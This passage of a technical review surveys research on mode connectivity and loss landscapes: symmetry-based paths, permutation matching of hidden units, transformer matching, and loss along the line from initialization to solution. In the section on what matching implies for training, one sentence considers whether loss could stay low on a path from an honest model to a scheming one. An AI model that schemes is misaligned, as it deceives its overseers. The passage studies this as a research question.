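*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* instead uses symmetries of the weights to explain these paths. For example, a two-layer linear network, which has no activation functions, outputs W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ by gW₁ and W₂ by W₂g⁻¹, for any invertible matrix g, leaves this output unchanged. Changing g gradually therefore moves the network along a path of exactly constant loss.

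Not every g can be reached in this way. A matrix with a positive determinant cannot change continuously into one with a negative determinant without becoming non-invertible on the way. The solutions of a two-layer network with square, invertible weights therefore form two separate pieces, and with l layers they form 2^(l−1). Making the network wider doesn't change this number, because the hidden layers are always exactly as wide as the input and output and so have no spare units. Swapping two hidden units flips the sign of the determinant, so reordering units can bring two solutions into the same piece. Adding a connection that skips a layer can reduce the number of pieces, for example from four to three in a three-layer network with one unit per layer.

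These results assume linear layers, square invertible weights and full-rank data, and no practical classifier meets all these conditions. For nonlinear networks, the paper gives an approximate curve along which the output changes by a bounded amount. An exact symmetry also connects only networks that compute the same function, whereas the solutions in the 2018 experiments made different mistakes. Symmetry may explain part of each low-loss region, but it cannot explain the paths between networks that compute different functions.

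### Doubts about the 2018 methods

Tian and colleagues argue that neither of the 2018 methods reliably connects independently trained networks. They point out that a training script released with Garipov and colleagues' paper sets the random seed to 1 by default, so running it twice without changing the seed produces two networks with identical starting weights. When Tian and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks this way, the cosine similarity between the networks' weights, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.45 to 0.98 across layers. With different seeds, it was close to zero. When they tried to join two networks with different seeds, the training loss on the path rose above 1.15.

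This is a problem for anyone who used the script unmodified, but it is weaker evidence against the published table, because Garipov and colleagues write that they used different random initializations and ran the curve experiments in TensorFlow, while the faulty script is written in PyTorch. The failed connection also involved only one pair of networks.

Tian and colleagues add, correctly, that two networks from the 2018 paper's experiment on ImageNet, a far larger image collection, both came from one pretrained model. That experiment trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for five more epochs and averaged the predictions of four versions, which lowered the error from 23.9% to 23.3%. It did not search for a curve between independent networks, so it is not evidence that independent ImageNet networks are connected.

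The chain method also did poorly when Tian and colleagues ran it four times on ResNet-20 with the original code and standard settings. The highest training losses on the four paths were 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65, compared with a published average of 0.032. Part of the gap may come from the selection of links described above. Ten solutions make 45 pairs, and nine good links, or one in five, are enough to join them all. If only one search in five succeeded, four failures in a row would happen about 41% of the time. The reruns are good evidence that a single search often fails, but they don't rule out low-loss paths.

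### Moving one group of layers at a time

Tian and colleagues propose a method that walks from A to B in small steps. In each step it does the following:

1. Move the weights of a few chosen layers slightly towards their values in B.
2. Rescale those weights so that their variance is the same as before.
3. Train the network until its loss is back below a threshold, or until a maximum number of training steps.
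4. Rescale again and repeat.

The rescaling matters because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them. Halfway between two independent sets of weights with the same variance, the variance is half as large, which makes further training harder. The order in which the layers are moved matters even more. The method usually starts with the layers nearest the input and adds later ones in stages. When Tian and colleagues moved all layers of a ResNet-18 at once, the network ran into the barrier and stopped making progress.

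With the layers in a suitable order, the training loss along the path stayed at about 0.04 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and more tuning brought the maximum below 0.006. The method also worked for newer designs such as MobileNet, EfficientNet and a small transformer. For three of the designs, Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment on at least ten pairs and got very similar curves each time, which is better evidence of consistency than either 2018 paper provides. They could also join networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, which keeps weights small, by first scaling down the network with larger weights to match the other.

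The comparison with the chain method is not entirely fair, since ResNet-18 is a much bigger network than ResNet-20 despite its name, and bigger networks tend to be easier to connect. In a direct comparison on one pair of small transformers, the chain method failed and the new method found a path with a training loss below 0.3, which is an improvement but still some way from having no barrier.

Two other details limit what we can conclude from these paths. For ResNet-18, the test loss rose along the path even though the training loss stayed low, so the networks along it generalize worse than those at its ends. Finding a path between two trained ResNet-18s also took the equivalent of at least 3,584 epochs, compared with 30 to train one.

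Tian and colleagues suggest that all the solutions SGD reaches may belong to one connected region of low loss, whatever the random seed or training settings. Draxler and colleagues had conjectured much the same. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that no theory supports this for the networks in question. The experiments can't establish it alone either, because connecting a finite number of pairs doesn't rule out a solution with no low-loss path to the rest.

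### Generative and contrastive models

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* applies the layer-by-layer method to a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions.

The diffusion model and NanoCLIP both needed changes to the method. The diffusion model compresses an image and then expands it, with direct connections between layers that work at the same resolution, so the search moves each connected pair of layers together, from the outermost pair to the innermost. For NanoCLIP, the search alternates between the image half and the text half to keep them in agreement. Plain SGD also failed to bring the loss back down after each move, so the paper replaces it with Adam, which sets a separate step size for every parameter.

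The paper reports low-loss paths for both models, but with much less evidence than there is for classifiers. It tested only one pair of networks per model, and in both models several layers did not reach their final values. The results show that such paths exist outside classification, but give little indication of how often one could find them.

### Solutions from AdamW and from Muon

Most of these experiments join networks trained with the same optimizer. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) study AdamW, the standard choice for large networks, and Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. If training converges with weight decay of strength λ, AdamW limits the size of each weight to 1/λ, while Muon limits each matrix's largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch an input, to 1/λ. The two optimizers can therefore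 favour different parts of the set of solutions.

For relu networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the network is wide enough, any two zero-loss solutions within either limit can be joined by a path that stays at zero loss and within that limit. For Muon, the theorem applies to networks with at least 4P hidden units, where P is the number of different on-off patterns that a hidden unit can produce across the training examples. With 1,000 examples of ten numbers each, P can exceed 10²¹. For AdamW, the required width depends only on the data and λ, but there is no simple formula for it. Solutions of narrower networks may also be connected, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

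In very wide networks, the AdamW set and the Muon set both lie within one connected set of zero-loss solutions. The two sets may overlap or be separate, depending on the data and the strength of weight decay. If they are separate, a zero-loss path still joins them, but it must pass through solutions that violate both limits.

Narrow networks can have true barriers. Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset in which every input a is paired with its opposite, −a, and both require a nonzero output. The network has two hidden units and no biases, so a unit that responds to a cannot respond to −a, and each unit must handle one input from each pair. As in the |x| network, the units cannot exchange roles without raising the loss. Each way of dividing the pairs gives a separate piece of the solution set, and for suitable data AdamW's limit lies in one piece and Muon's in another. Every path between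 those two pieces then reaches a loss of at least ½. Practical networks have far more than two units, so the example proves that the choice of optimizer can put solutions on opposite sides of a barrier, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

Zhang and colleagues used small GPT-2 language models with 30 to 50 million parameters. They first matched the units of the two models, then trained a path with one bend, following Garipov and colleagues. Across five text datasets, the barrier in validation loss between two models trained with AdamW was 0.26 to 0.45 on the straight line after matching and 0.04 to 0.06 on the bent path. For two models trained with Muon, it was 0.18 to 0.43 on the straight line and 0.01 to 0.06 on the bent path. Matching re-expresses the second model with different weights, so these paths don't show whether the original pair is connected.

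The loss along a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model started at 3.51, rose to 3.55 at the highest reported point and ended at 3.48. The rise is small, though no smaller than the difference between the two models. Zhang and colleagues also tracked how evenly a weight matrix spreads its strength over different directions. This measure climbed steadily from 61 to 140 along the path, but hardly changed between two models trained with the same optimizer. Reordering or rotating a model's units doesn't change the measure, so the networks in the middle cannot be just reordered or rotated versions of either end. They also behaved differently, with a lower loss than a blend of the losses at the two ends on text from a source that neither model had trained on.

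## Barriers that shrink when hidden units are matched

Curved paths go around the barrier on the straight line between two trained networks, but they don't explain why the barrier is there. In 2021 Entezari and colleagues suggested that it may be there because the two networks are largely the same, with their hidden units in a different order. If so, reordering one network's units to match the other's should remove most of the barrier, as it does in the |x| network when its two units have swapped places.

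### The permutation conjecture

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if networks are wide enough, SGD almost always ends in a set of solutions whose hidden units can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the line between any two of them. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early evidence, which includes a theorem about networks with one hidden layer at their random starting weights. If the layer is wide enough, some reordering very probably removes the barrier between two such networks. The theorem does not cover the networks after training.

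Entezari and colleagues also reordered the hidden units of a single trained network at random and measured the barriers between the resulting copies. The copies lay in separate basins, and the barriers between them had about the same distribution as those between independently trained networks. The conjecture predicts this similarity, since it implies that independent runs find roughly the same network with its units in a random order. But interpolating between any two unrelated settings of the weights might raise the loss by about the same amount, whatever functions they compute, so the similarity is weak evidence. A direct test has to find an ordering of the units that removes the barrier between independently trained networks.

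### Matching as an assignment problem

A layer with hundreds of units has too many orderings to try them all. Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth et al., 2022) treats the search for a good ordering as an *assignment problem*, where the goal is to pair each unit in network A with one unit in network B in the way that maximizes the total similarity of the pairs.

*Weight matching* compares the units' weights. Write aᵢ for the list of weights of unit i in A, bⱼ for that of unit j in B, and π(i) for the unit in B that the matching pairs with unit i. The squared distance between the two layers is then

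Σ‖aᵢ − b_π(i)‖² = Σ‖aᵢ‖² + Σ‖bⱼ‖² − 2 Σ aᵢ·b_π(i)

Reordering affects only the last sum, so the layers are closest when the inner products of the paired units have the largest total. Taking the best pair first can miss that total. Suppose unit 1 in A has inner products of 5 and 4 with units 1 and 2 in B, and unit 2 in A has inner products of 4 and 1 with them. Taking the 5 first leaves only the 1, for a total of 6, whereas the crossed pairing gives 8. Standard algorithms find the best total for one layer quickly and exactly.

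With several layers the problem becomes much harder, because each weight matrix sits between two sets of units. Its rows follow the order of its own layer and its columns follow the order of the layer before, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. Git Re-Basin settles for a good one:

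1. Visit the hidden layers in random order.
2. For each layer, hold its neighbours fixed, solve the assignment problem and reorder B's units accordingly.
3. Repeat until the total similarity stops rising.

*Activation matching* runs both networks on the training data, records every unit's outputs, and pairs units whose outputs are similar. Reordering the units in one layer does not change the outputs of units in other layers, so one pass through the network is enough. Unlike weight matching, this method needs data.

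Neither method uses the loss on the line between A and B, so if the barrier falls, the drop reflects a property of the networks rather than a search for a lower barrier.

### How far the barriers fall

Sharma and colleagues repeated the procedure on VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Matching reduced the rise in error rate along the line between two networks from about 70 percentage points to between 3 and 8. They call the matched networks "essentially linearly connected", meaning that matching has made the barrier much lower. Most of these pairs would still have a barrier under the 2% tolerance that Frankle and colleagues used.

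Matching works less well on narrower networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ainsworth and colleagues had to make VGG-16 four times as wide as usual, and ResNet-20 thirty-two times as wide, to reduce the barrier sufficiently on CIFAR-10. A network with 32 times as many units per layer has about a thousand times as many weights. Kiss and colleagues found that large barriers remained after matching in ResNet-20s of standard and double width. It is unclear whether narrow networks have no good ordering of their hidden units or the matching methods fail to find it.

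The search can miss good orderings. Sharma and colleagues saved copies of two networks throughout training and applied the ordering they found at the end to each earlier pair. The barrier was only 3 to 8 points at every stage. But when they ran weight matching on the earlier pairs themselves, it failed to line them up until about epoch 80, apparently because it relies on large weights that appear late in training.

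Sharma and colleagues also tested whether matched networks share more than a low-loss line. A network can often train to full accuracy with most of its weights removed, but finding the right ones to remove takes many rounds of training and pruning. They did this for network A, then removed the corresponding weights from the reordered B, reset the rest to values from early in training, and trained it again. B still reached its original accuracy with about 7% of its weights. Without the reordering, removing the weights chosen for A failed at every level of pruning. So matched units seem to play similar roles in the two networks.

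### Averaged units that fade

Even well-matched units do not behave identically, and averaging them makes their signals weaker. Suppose that a unit in A and its partner in B each have outputs with variance σ², and that the correlation between them is ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of 1 preserves all the variance, but a correlation of 0.4 reduces it to 70% of its original value. If every layer lost this much and nothing restored it, the typical size of the signal after ten layers would be about a sixth of the original. The averaged network could then perform badly even if its units still responded to the right things.

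Jordan and colleagues corrected this collapse in *REPAIR* (2022). They rescale and shift each unit of the averaged network until the mean and spread of its activations match a blend of those in A and B. Git Re-Basin had relied on layer normalization, and this correction extended the results to networks with batch normalization or no normalization. Networks with batch normalization need the correction because their stored averages, taken from A and B, are wrong for the averaged network.

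REPAIR is useful for merging two networks, but it weakens the result as evidence about the loss landscape, because rescaling a unit is equivalent to changing its weights, so the repaired network is no longer on the straight line between the original two. REPAIR instead finds a curve of low-loss networks between them, which is less surprising after the experiments of 2018.

### Very wide networks that need no matching

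Ito and colleagues averaged very wide networks without matching their hidden units and found that accuracy hardly fell. This is a reason to doubt the usual explanation for why width helps, which is that a wider layer has more orderings, so a good one is more likely to exist. The table shows how many percentage points the midpoint's accuracy lies below that of the ends, averaged over three pairs of networks.

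| Network and data | Width | Drop without matching | Drop after weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The results vary too much between pairs to conclude that matching made things worse, but matching plainly wasn't necessary. Randomly shuffling the units before averaging did no harm either.

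Their explanation is that each network uses only a small share of its units, and that two networks rarely use the same ones. Consider layer ℓ of the averaged network. Its weights are (W_A + W_B)/2, and suppose that its input is the sum of the two networks' signals, z_A + z_B, times (½)^(ℓ−1). The layer then computes

(½)^ℓ (W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A)

The last two terms come from applying each network's weights to the other's signals. They almost vanish in very wide networks, because each network's weights hardly respond to units that network doesn't use. The two remaining signals mostly occupy different units, so the ReLU function acts on them almost separately. The result is (½)^ℓ times the sum of what the original networks compute at that layer. The averaged network therefore contains both originals side by side, and its predictions are close to those of an ensemble that adds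 their outputs.

The factor (½)^ℓ doesn't change which class gets the highest output, but by shrinking the outputs it can make the network much less confident. Normalization layers undo some of the shrinkage. There was still a barrier in the loss along the line until Ito and colleagues rescaled the final outputs, which brought the loss down to that of the ends. They estimated the scaling factor from a fifth of the test images.

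The effect also depends on the weight decay used in training. Ito and colleagues mostly used 0.003, which pushes networks towards using few units. When they reduced it to 0.0001, the value that Kiss and colleagues use for ResNet-20, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. So the result holds for wide networks that training has made sparse. The experiments also cover only small images.

A low barrier after matching at extreme widths may therefore mean either that the two networks have corresponding units or that they barely interact. The second explanation doesn't work at ordinary widths, because when Sharma and colleagues averaged VGG-16 networks without matching their units, the networks interfered so badly that the error rose by 70 points.

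### Matching more than two networks

Matching A with B and B with C doesn't guarantee that A and C line up. Sharma and colleagues therefore distinguish two claims about a set of networks, where P[B] stands for network B after the reordering P:

- *Weak linear connectivity*: for every pair A and B, there is a reordering P such that the line from A to P[B] has almost no barrier. P can be different for every pair.
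- *Strong linear connectivity*: every network has one reordering of its own, and once each network is in that order, there is almost no barrier between any two of them.

The weak claim allows a different reordering for each pair of networks, which comes to 499,500 reorderings for a thousand networks. Under the strong claim there are only a thousand, one for each network. The idea that every solution lies in one shared basin once its units are in the right order depends on the strong claim. Nearly all the experiments match networks in pairs, so they support only the weak claim.

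The formal version of the conjecture by Entezari and colleagues is stronger than either. Under it, each network in the set has one reordering that removes the barrier to *every* network in the set, including its own original version, while the others stay as they are. The reordered copy would therefore lie in the same basin as the original and in the same basin as any other solution, so two straight segments through such a copy would join any two solutions without any matching. Sharma and colleagues know of no direct evidence for this, and they think the informal statement, the theorem and the illustration in the original work all fit weaker claims better.

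To look for strong connectivity, they trained three networks, A, B and C, matched A and B separately with C, and measured the barrier between A and B. The barrier fell as the networks got wider, which led them to conjecture that very wide networks are strongly connected. But it remained much higher than when they matched A and B directly. The orderings that matched A and B with C therefore didn't match them as well with each other, though the matching methods may have missed orderings that suit all three.

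Even strong connectivity wouldn't make the landscape convex. It rules out barriers on the lines between trained solutions, but not on the lines between points partway along those lines.

### Why transformers need more than reordering

Reordering suits ordinary hidden layers because the activation function acts on each unit separately. A transformer, the design behind current language models, also has a *residual stream*, a list of numbers for each word or image patch that every layer reads from and adds to. No activation function acts directly on this list, and the only nonlinear step applied to it is normalization, which divides the list by its overall size.

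Rotating the list of numbers in the stream doesn't change its size. If every layer that writes to the stream applies the same rotation, and every layer that reads from it undoes the rotation, the transformer computes exactly what it did before. Two independently trained transformers can therefore store the same information in different directions. Suppose the stream had only two numbers, and one model represented a feature as (1, 0) while the other used (0.71, 0.71). Swapping the second model's two numbers still gives (0.71, 0.71), but rotating them by 45 degrees lines them up with the first model's.

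Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, allows still more freedom. Each attention head multiplies its input by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and the pattern of attention depends only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, one can replace W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ. The two changes cancel:

W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The same holds for the two matrices that determine what a head passes on. The heads in a layer can also change places.

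*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) extends matching to these symmetries. Its version of weight matching reorders the hidden units and the heads, and uses a standard formula to find the rotation that brings the two residual streams closest together. It matches heads by comparing the products of their matrices, which don't depend on M.

They also introduce *learned matching*, which starts from the result of weight matching and improves it with the loss:

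1. Apply the current reorderings and rotation to B.
2. Average A and the transformed B, with a random share of 40% to 60% for each.
3. Compute the averaged model's loss on a batch of training data.
4. Use the gradient to change the reorderings and the rotation so that this loss falls.

Gradient descent changes only B's weights, without changing the function either model computes. The table gives the highest rise in test loss on the line between two models. The six-layer vision transformers classify CIFAR images, and the small GPT-2 models, which also have six layers, predict text from books.

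| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For the vision models, rotation reduces the barrier from low to zero. For GPT-2 a barrier of 0.41 remains, so the model at the worst point assigns the correct next token about two-thirds of the probability that the original models do, on a geometric average. This barrier is much lower than 4.35, but it comes from a single pair of small models.

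Learned matching directly optimizes for low loss on the line between two models, so its success is weaker evidence that the models are alike than the success of plain weight matching. With enough freedom, the search might find a transformation that works even for models with little in common. Theus and colleagues report two results that count against this. Learning left the pairing of heads and hidden units essentially unchanged and made only modest corrections to the rotation. When learning started without weight matching, a barrier remained after 15 passes through the data, whereas one or two passes were enough when it started from the weight-matched solution. Most of the correspondence could therefore already be found from the weights.

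### Pretrained models with billions of parameters

This last observation no longer holds for large pretrained models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used models that others had published. For each size of the Pythia language models, they paired the version trained on a large text collection with the version trained on the same collection with duplicates removed. In each pair of vision transformers, only one model had trained on a larger image collection before training on ImageNet.

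They keep the reordering from weight matching fixed, and use the loss to train the rotation, an overall scale, and the invertible maps inside each attention head. They also transform both models rather than one, which they call dual learned matching. This only makes a good transformation easier to find. It adds no new possibilities, because the two transformations can always be combined into a single one applied to B. The barriers below are for ImageNet and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

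| Method | ViT-Large | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.48 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching by Theus and colleagues | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Improved learned matching, one model transformed | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Dual learned matching | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Weight matching alone did almost nothing here, so nearly all of the improvement came from training the maps on the loss. The residual stream of Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 numbers, and a rotation in that many dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable angles, not counting the maps inside the attention heads. The transformed models still compute exactly what they did before, so the low-loss line does connect models equivalent to the originals. But it is less clear than for small image classifiers that the two models resembled each other before this training.

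Results for the largest language models were mixed. Matching hidden units lowered the barrier from 3.74 to 0.18 for Pythia-6.9B and from 8.10 to 1.53 for OLMo-7B. At the midpoint between the matched OLMo models, perplexity was about 52, compared with 11 and 12 for the two models themselves. Li and Shen suggest that data, initialization or the course of training might explain the difference between Pythia and OLMo, but they didn't test which.

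Li and Shen trained the maps on WikiText and also measured the barrier on it, which makes the barriers for language models look smaller than they otherwise would. Training the maps can't change the functions of the two original models, but it can fit the models between them to WikiText, and it did. For Pythia-6.9B, perplexity was about 13 at the ends, 9.7 a tenth of the way along, and 15.7 in the middle. The loss in the middle is 0.18 higher than at the ends and 0.48 higher than at the lowest point on the line, and a network that started near one end would face the larger rise.

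Merged models can also lose much of their ability while their loss on WikiText stays low. On a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B answered 84% correctly, the unmatched average 36% and the matched average 64%. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, accuracy fell from 71% to 56%, not far above guessing. Li and Shen point out that they trained the maps on relatively little text and on none of these tasks, so better results may be possible.

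### Small peaks near the ends

Points on the line between matched networks can also perform better than its ends without any training on the loss. Kiss and colleagues matched 50 pairs of ResNet-20s by their weights alone and moved one network a small way towards the other. At 16 times the standard width, moving it a tenth of the way raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. The gain was 0.12 points at eight times the width, 0.05 at four times, and negligible in narrower networks.

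The direction of the move matters, since accuracy fell slightly when the second network was unmatched and didn't improve when they moved the same distance towards a random point. They also rule out the possibility that the move simply copies the second network's answers. When it corrected a mistake, the new answer agreed with the second network hardly more often than with an unrelated third one. They suspect that the matched network acts as well-informed smoothing, but leave the question open.

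The peaks support the view that matched networks share real structure. They don't imply that training would move along the line, because they are peaks in test accuracy and gradient descent follows the training loss. A gain of 0.18 points is also small, amounting to 18 more correct classifications on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

### What matching implies for training

Matching leaves the barrier between A and B as high as before. The low-loss line runs from A to P[B], a reordered copy of B calculated by comparing the two networks after training. To get from B to P[B] along a straight line, training would have to cross the kind of barrier that Entezari and colleagues found between reordered copies of one network. Gradient descent never makes that jump because it takes small steps.

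However, someone who thinks that barriers rarely block training can point out that undoing the reordering at both ends leaves every loss on the line unchanged, so an equally good line runs from B itself to a reordered copy of A. That copy behaves exactly like A, so if only A's behaviour matters, training at B doesn't need to reach A's particular weights or make a jump. For pairs that match well, this does support the claim that low-loss paths exist, and the paths are straight.

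The reply can't explain why training would take this path. The methods need both trained networks to find the path's endpoint, and a training run at B doesn't have access to A. The loss along the line is also flat at best, and for the standard VGG-16 networks the error is several points higher in the middle than at the ends.

The deeper difficulty is that successful matching is a sign that the two networks work in much the same way. Weight matching lowers the barrier when the units of A have close counterparts in B, and the pruning experiment suggests that those counterparts have similar functions. A line between such networks mostly exchanges one version of a solution for another. An honest model and a schemer might share many units, such as those that handle grammar or arithmetic, but the units that make one a schemer would have no counterparts in the honest model. Evidence that similar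 networks are connected doesn't show whether loss could stay low along a line that adds those units.

The very wide networks are a partial exception, because they can be combined even when their units don't correspond. The algebra doesn't require the two networks to reach their answers in the same way, so an averaged network could in principle contain two different strategies. But Ito and colleagues trained both networks on the same data with the same method, and never tested a pair known to use different strategies.

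## Loss along the straight line from initialization to solution

Monotonic linear interpolation is the steady fall of the loss along the straight line from a network's random initial parameters to its trained ones. It concerns a single training run, whereas curve-finding and matching both start from two trained networks.

The loss also falls monotonically along this line in convex problems, whose landscapes are shaped like a single bowl. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) mentions that researchers have therefore used monotonic interpolation as a rough measure of how well-behaved a landscape is. But the loss can fall along one line even when the landscape as a whole is far from convex.

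### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, asked whether SGD has to escape a series of local minima or rarely meets any. They took the initial parameters θ₀ and the final parameters θ_T, and computed the loss on the whole training set at

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_T

for a series of values of α from 0, the untrained network, to 1, the trained one.

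Their seven models included several classifiers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a recurrent network for text. In most cases the loss fell smoothly to the solution along an approximately convex curve, apart from some flattening near the start. To check for small bumps, they tested 200 points along one of the MNIST lines, then another 200 in its first hundredth and 200 in its last, and found none.

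For two models, the loss did not fall steadily along the line. The convolutional network had a wide, low barrier near the start, perhaps because its initial weights were too large. The line for a generative model of digits had a second local minimum with high loss, which SGD's path did not come near.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that SGD succeeds on these tasks because they are "relatively easy to optimize". They argued that if the right direction were known at the start, trying a few points along it would be enough to train the network well. They added that they had studied only networks that perform very well. Researchers may have arrived at those networks by discarding settings that lead to harder landscapes.

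### Measuring the largest rise

Goodfellow and colleagues mostly judged the curves by eye. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, gave the property an exact definition: L(θ(α₂)) must be no higher than L(θ(α₁)) whenever α₁ < α₂. They call a line *Δ-monotonic* if the loss never rises by Δ or more between an earlier point and a later one. The useful number is the smallest such Δ, which is in effect the height of the largest rise:

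largest rise = max over α₁ < α₂ of { L(θ(α₂)) − L(θ(α₁)) }

Suppose the loss at six points along the line is 2.3, 2.0, 2.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 0. It rises twice, by 0.2 and by 0.1, so the largest rise is 0.2. A rise can be measured from any point to any later point, so a slow climb over many points counts in full. If the loss never rises, the largest rise is zero, however long the loss stays flat.

### Choices that make the loss rise

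Lucas and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and measured the loss at 50 steps along each line. The table shows how often the loss rose somewhere on the line for fully connected classifiers of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. It includes only runs with a final training loss below 0.1, with the number of runs in brackets. Batch normalization standardizes each unit's activations across a batch of examples.

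| Optimizer | Batch normalization | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | yes | 0% (20) | 0% (24) | 0% (24) | 83% (24) |
| SGD | no | 0% (4) | 0% (12) | 20% (20) | 0% (4) |
| Adam | yes | 17% (24) | 83% (24) | 100% (16) | 100% (4) |
| Adam | no | 0% (24) | 0% (12) | no such runs | no such runs |

The loss never rose with SGD and a small learning rate. Large learning rates, Adam and batch normalization made rises more common, especially in combination. Width, depth, activation function and initialization method made less difference in most settings.

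For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization, initialization affected how often the loss rose along the line. With the usual initialization, it rose on 54% of the lines for SGD and 77% for Adam. When each block of layers was initialized to pass its input through unchanged, it rose on 0% and 27%. In the SGD runs with the usual initialization where the loss rose, the average rise was 0.79, about a third of an untrained network's loss.

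Lucas and colleagues left out the runs that didn't reach a low loss, so all of these networks trained successfully. SGD or Adam reached a solution even in groups where the loss rose somewhere along every line. A barrier on the straight line is therefore poor evidence that training is difficult, and the absence of a barrier can't be what makes training succeed in general.

### Outputs that move in nearly a straight line

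To explain why the loss so often falls, Lucas and colleagues look at the network's outputs. For one input, the output is a list of numbers that traces a curve as α goes from 0 to 1. If the output depended linearly on the parameters, this curve would be a straight line, and a convex loss that is lowest at α = 1 would fall all the way along it.

Real networks aren't linear in their parameters, but the curves their outputs trace along the line are often close to straight. Lucas and colleagues measure the total angle a curve turns through, which they call its *Gauss length*. They prove that if the loss is the squared error, and the curve ends exactly at the correct output and has a Gauss length below 90 degrees, then the loss can only fall along the line.

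If the loss rises anywhere along the line, the network's output must turn by at least 90 degrees to reach the target. For the loss to rise, the output must at some point move at 90 degrees or more to the direction of the target. If it never turned by 90 degrees after that, it would keep making progress in the direction it was moving and end up past the target in that direction.

The theorem covers a single example, whereas the experiments average the loss over a whole dataset, and the classifiers use a different loss. Even so, curves that bent more tended to have larger rises in loss, even well beyond 90 degrees. The curves also tended to bend more when the parameters moved further during training. Large learning rates, Adam and batch normalization all increase that distance, which would explain why they make rises more common.

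The distance the parameters travel during training does not always explain whether the loss falls steadily along the line. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at fixed learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The loss fell steadily along the line for 0.001 and 0.1 but not for 0.01, even though the parameters traveled furthest at 0.1.

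### The long plateau in larger networks

Frankle (2020) repeated the 2014 experiment in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* and found the same smooth descent on MNIST. But for the larger VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the test loss stayed near its initial value along most of the line and dropped only close to the solution. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, he tested 100 points along the line and detected no drop before the end.

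The loss was still roughly monotonic, with slight rises on the lines for the two ResNets. But someone who knew the right direction and tried a few points along it would see almost no improvement, and the slope would give an optimizer little guidance. Frankle thinks an optimizer would be unlikely to follow this line.

Part of the plateau may be a measurement artifact, because batch normalization's stored averages are wrong in the middle of this line too. Lucas and colleagues recompute them at every point, while Frankle describes no such step. The wrong averages can't be the whole explanation, though, because later experiments found a plateau in VGG-16 networks without batch normalization.

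### Depth and biases

Depth alone is enough to produce a plateau. Consider a chain of L weights, w₁ to w_L, which multiplies its input by their product. It should turn an input of 1 into an output of 1, so the loss is (w₁w₂⋯w_L − 1)². Goodfellow and colleagues used the version with two weights as their simplest model. Let all the weights be equal and grow together from 0 to 1. At a fraction α of the way along, the output is α^L and the loss is

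(α^L − 1)²

| Number of weights L | Loss at α = 0.5 | Loss at α = 0.9 | α at which the loss has halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The loss falls along the whole line for every L, because α^L only increases. The output is a single number moving in one direction, so its path is straight, though its speed can vary. With ten weights, the output covers less than a thousandth of the distance in the first half of the line. All these chains compute the same function at the start and the same function at the end, so their loss curves differ in shape only because the chains have different numbers of weights.

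*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for deep classifiers that start with small weights, and includes the effect of biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. In a network with r layers of weights, and biases only in the last layer, the part of the output that depends on the input grows roughly as α^r, while the biases grow as α. The biases therefore dominate near the start of the line, and the network puts every image into the class with the largest bias.

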